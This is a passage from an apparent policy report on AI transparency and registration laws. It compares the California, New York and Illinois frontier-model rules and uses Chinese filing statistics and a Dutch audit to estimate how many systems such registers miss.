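California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar to New York's law but has no register. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that both use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

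A developer can therefore prepare one transparency report for both states, and anyone compiling a list of frontier models could start with those reports. The list would leave out unreleased models and any model that its developer wrongly thought was below the threshold.

Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties. An auditor who can see a company's training records can catch a false figure much more easily than an official who has only the company's form.

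### Missing and late entries

China's totals give some idea of how many companies had put off registering. The figures below combine data from the official October notice, Mondaq's guide, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | New registrations per month since the previous date |
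| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | – |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 24 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 34 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 67 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 112 |

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against misuse of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets. By September and October, monthly registrations were more than four times their level at the start of the year. New apps must account for some of the increase, since the pace of national filings also roughly doubled. But registrations grew much faster, which suggests that many apps had been online without registering and that the register was badly incomplete until officials started looking for them.

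The campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, about ten times the number of filings and registrations at the end of April. This total doesn't show how incomplete the register was, because it covers every kind of violation, including prohibited content, and Mondaq's guide doesn't say how many of the 14,000 had failed to file.

Registers of the algorithms that governments use are easier to check for completeness, because an auditor can ask every department what it runs and compare the answers with the register. When the Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5 per cent of them in the public algorithm register.

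Dutch departments had no legal duty to publish their systems at the time and faced no fine for leaving them out, so a compulsory scheme should register more than 5 per cent of systems. The figure is most relevant to schemes with many small filers, such as China's app registrations and the EU's high-risk database, where an organisation may not realise that ordinary office software needs an entry.

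New York's list should be much easier to complete. Few companies have both $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials can identify most of them from the news. Registered developers also have a reason to report a missing competitor, because each additional company reduces their share of the office's costs.
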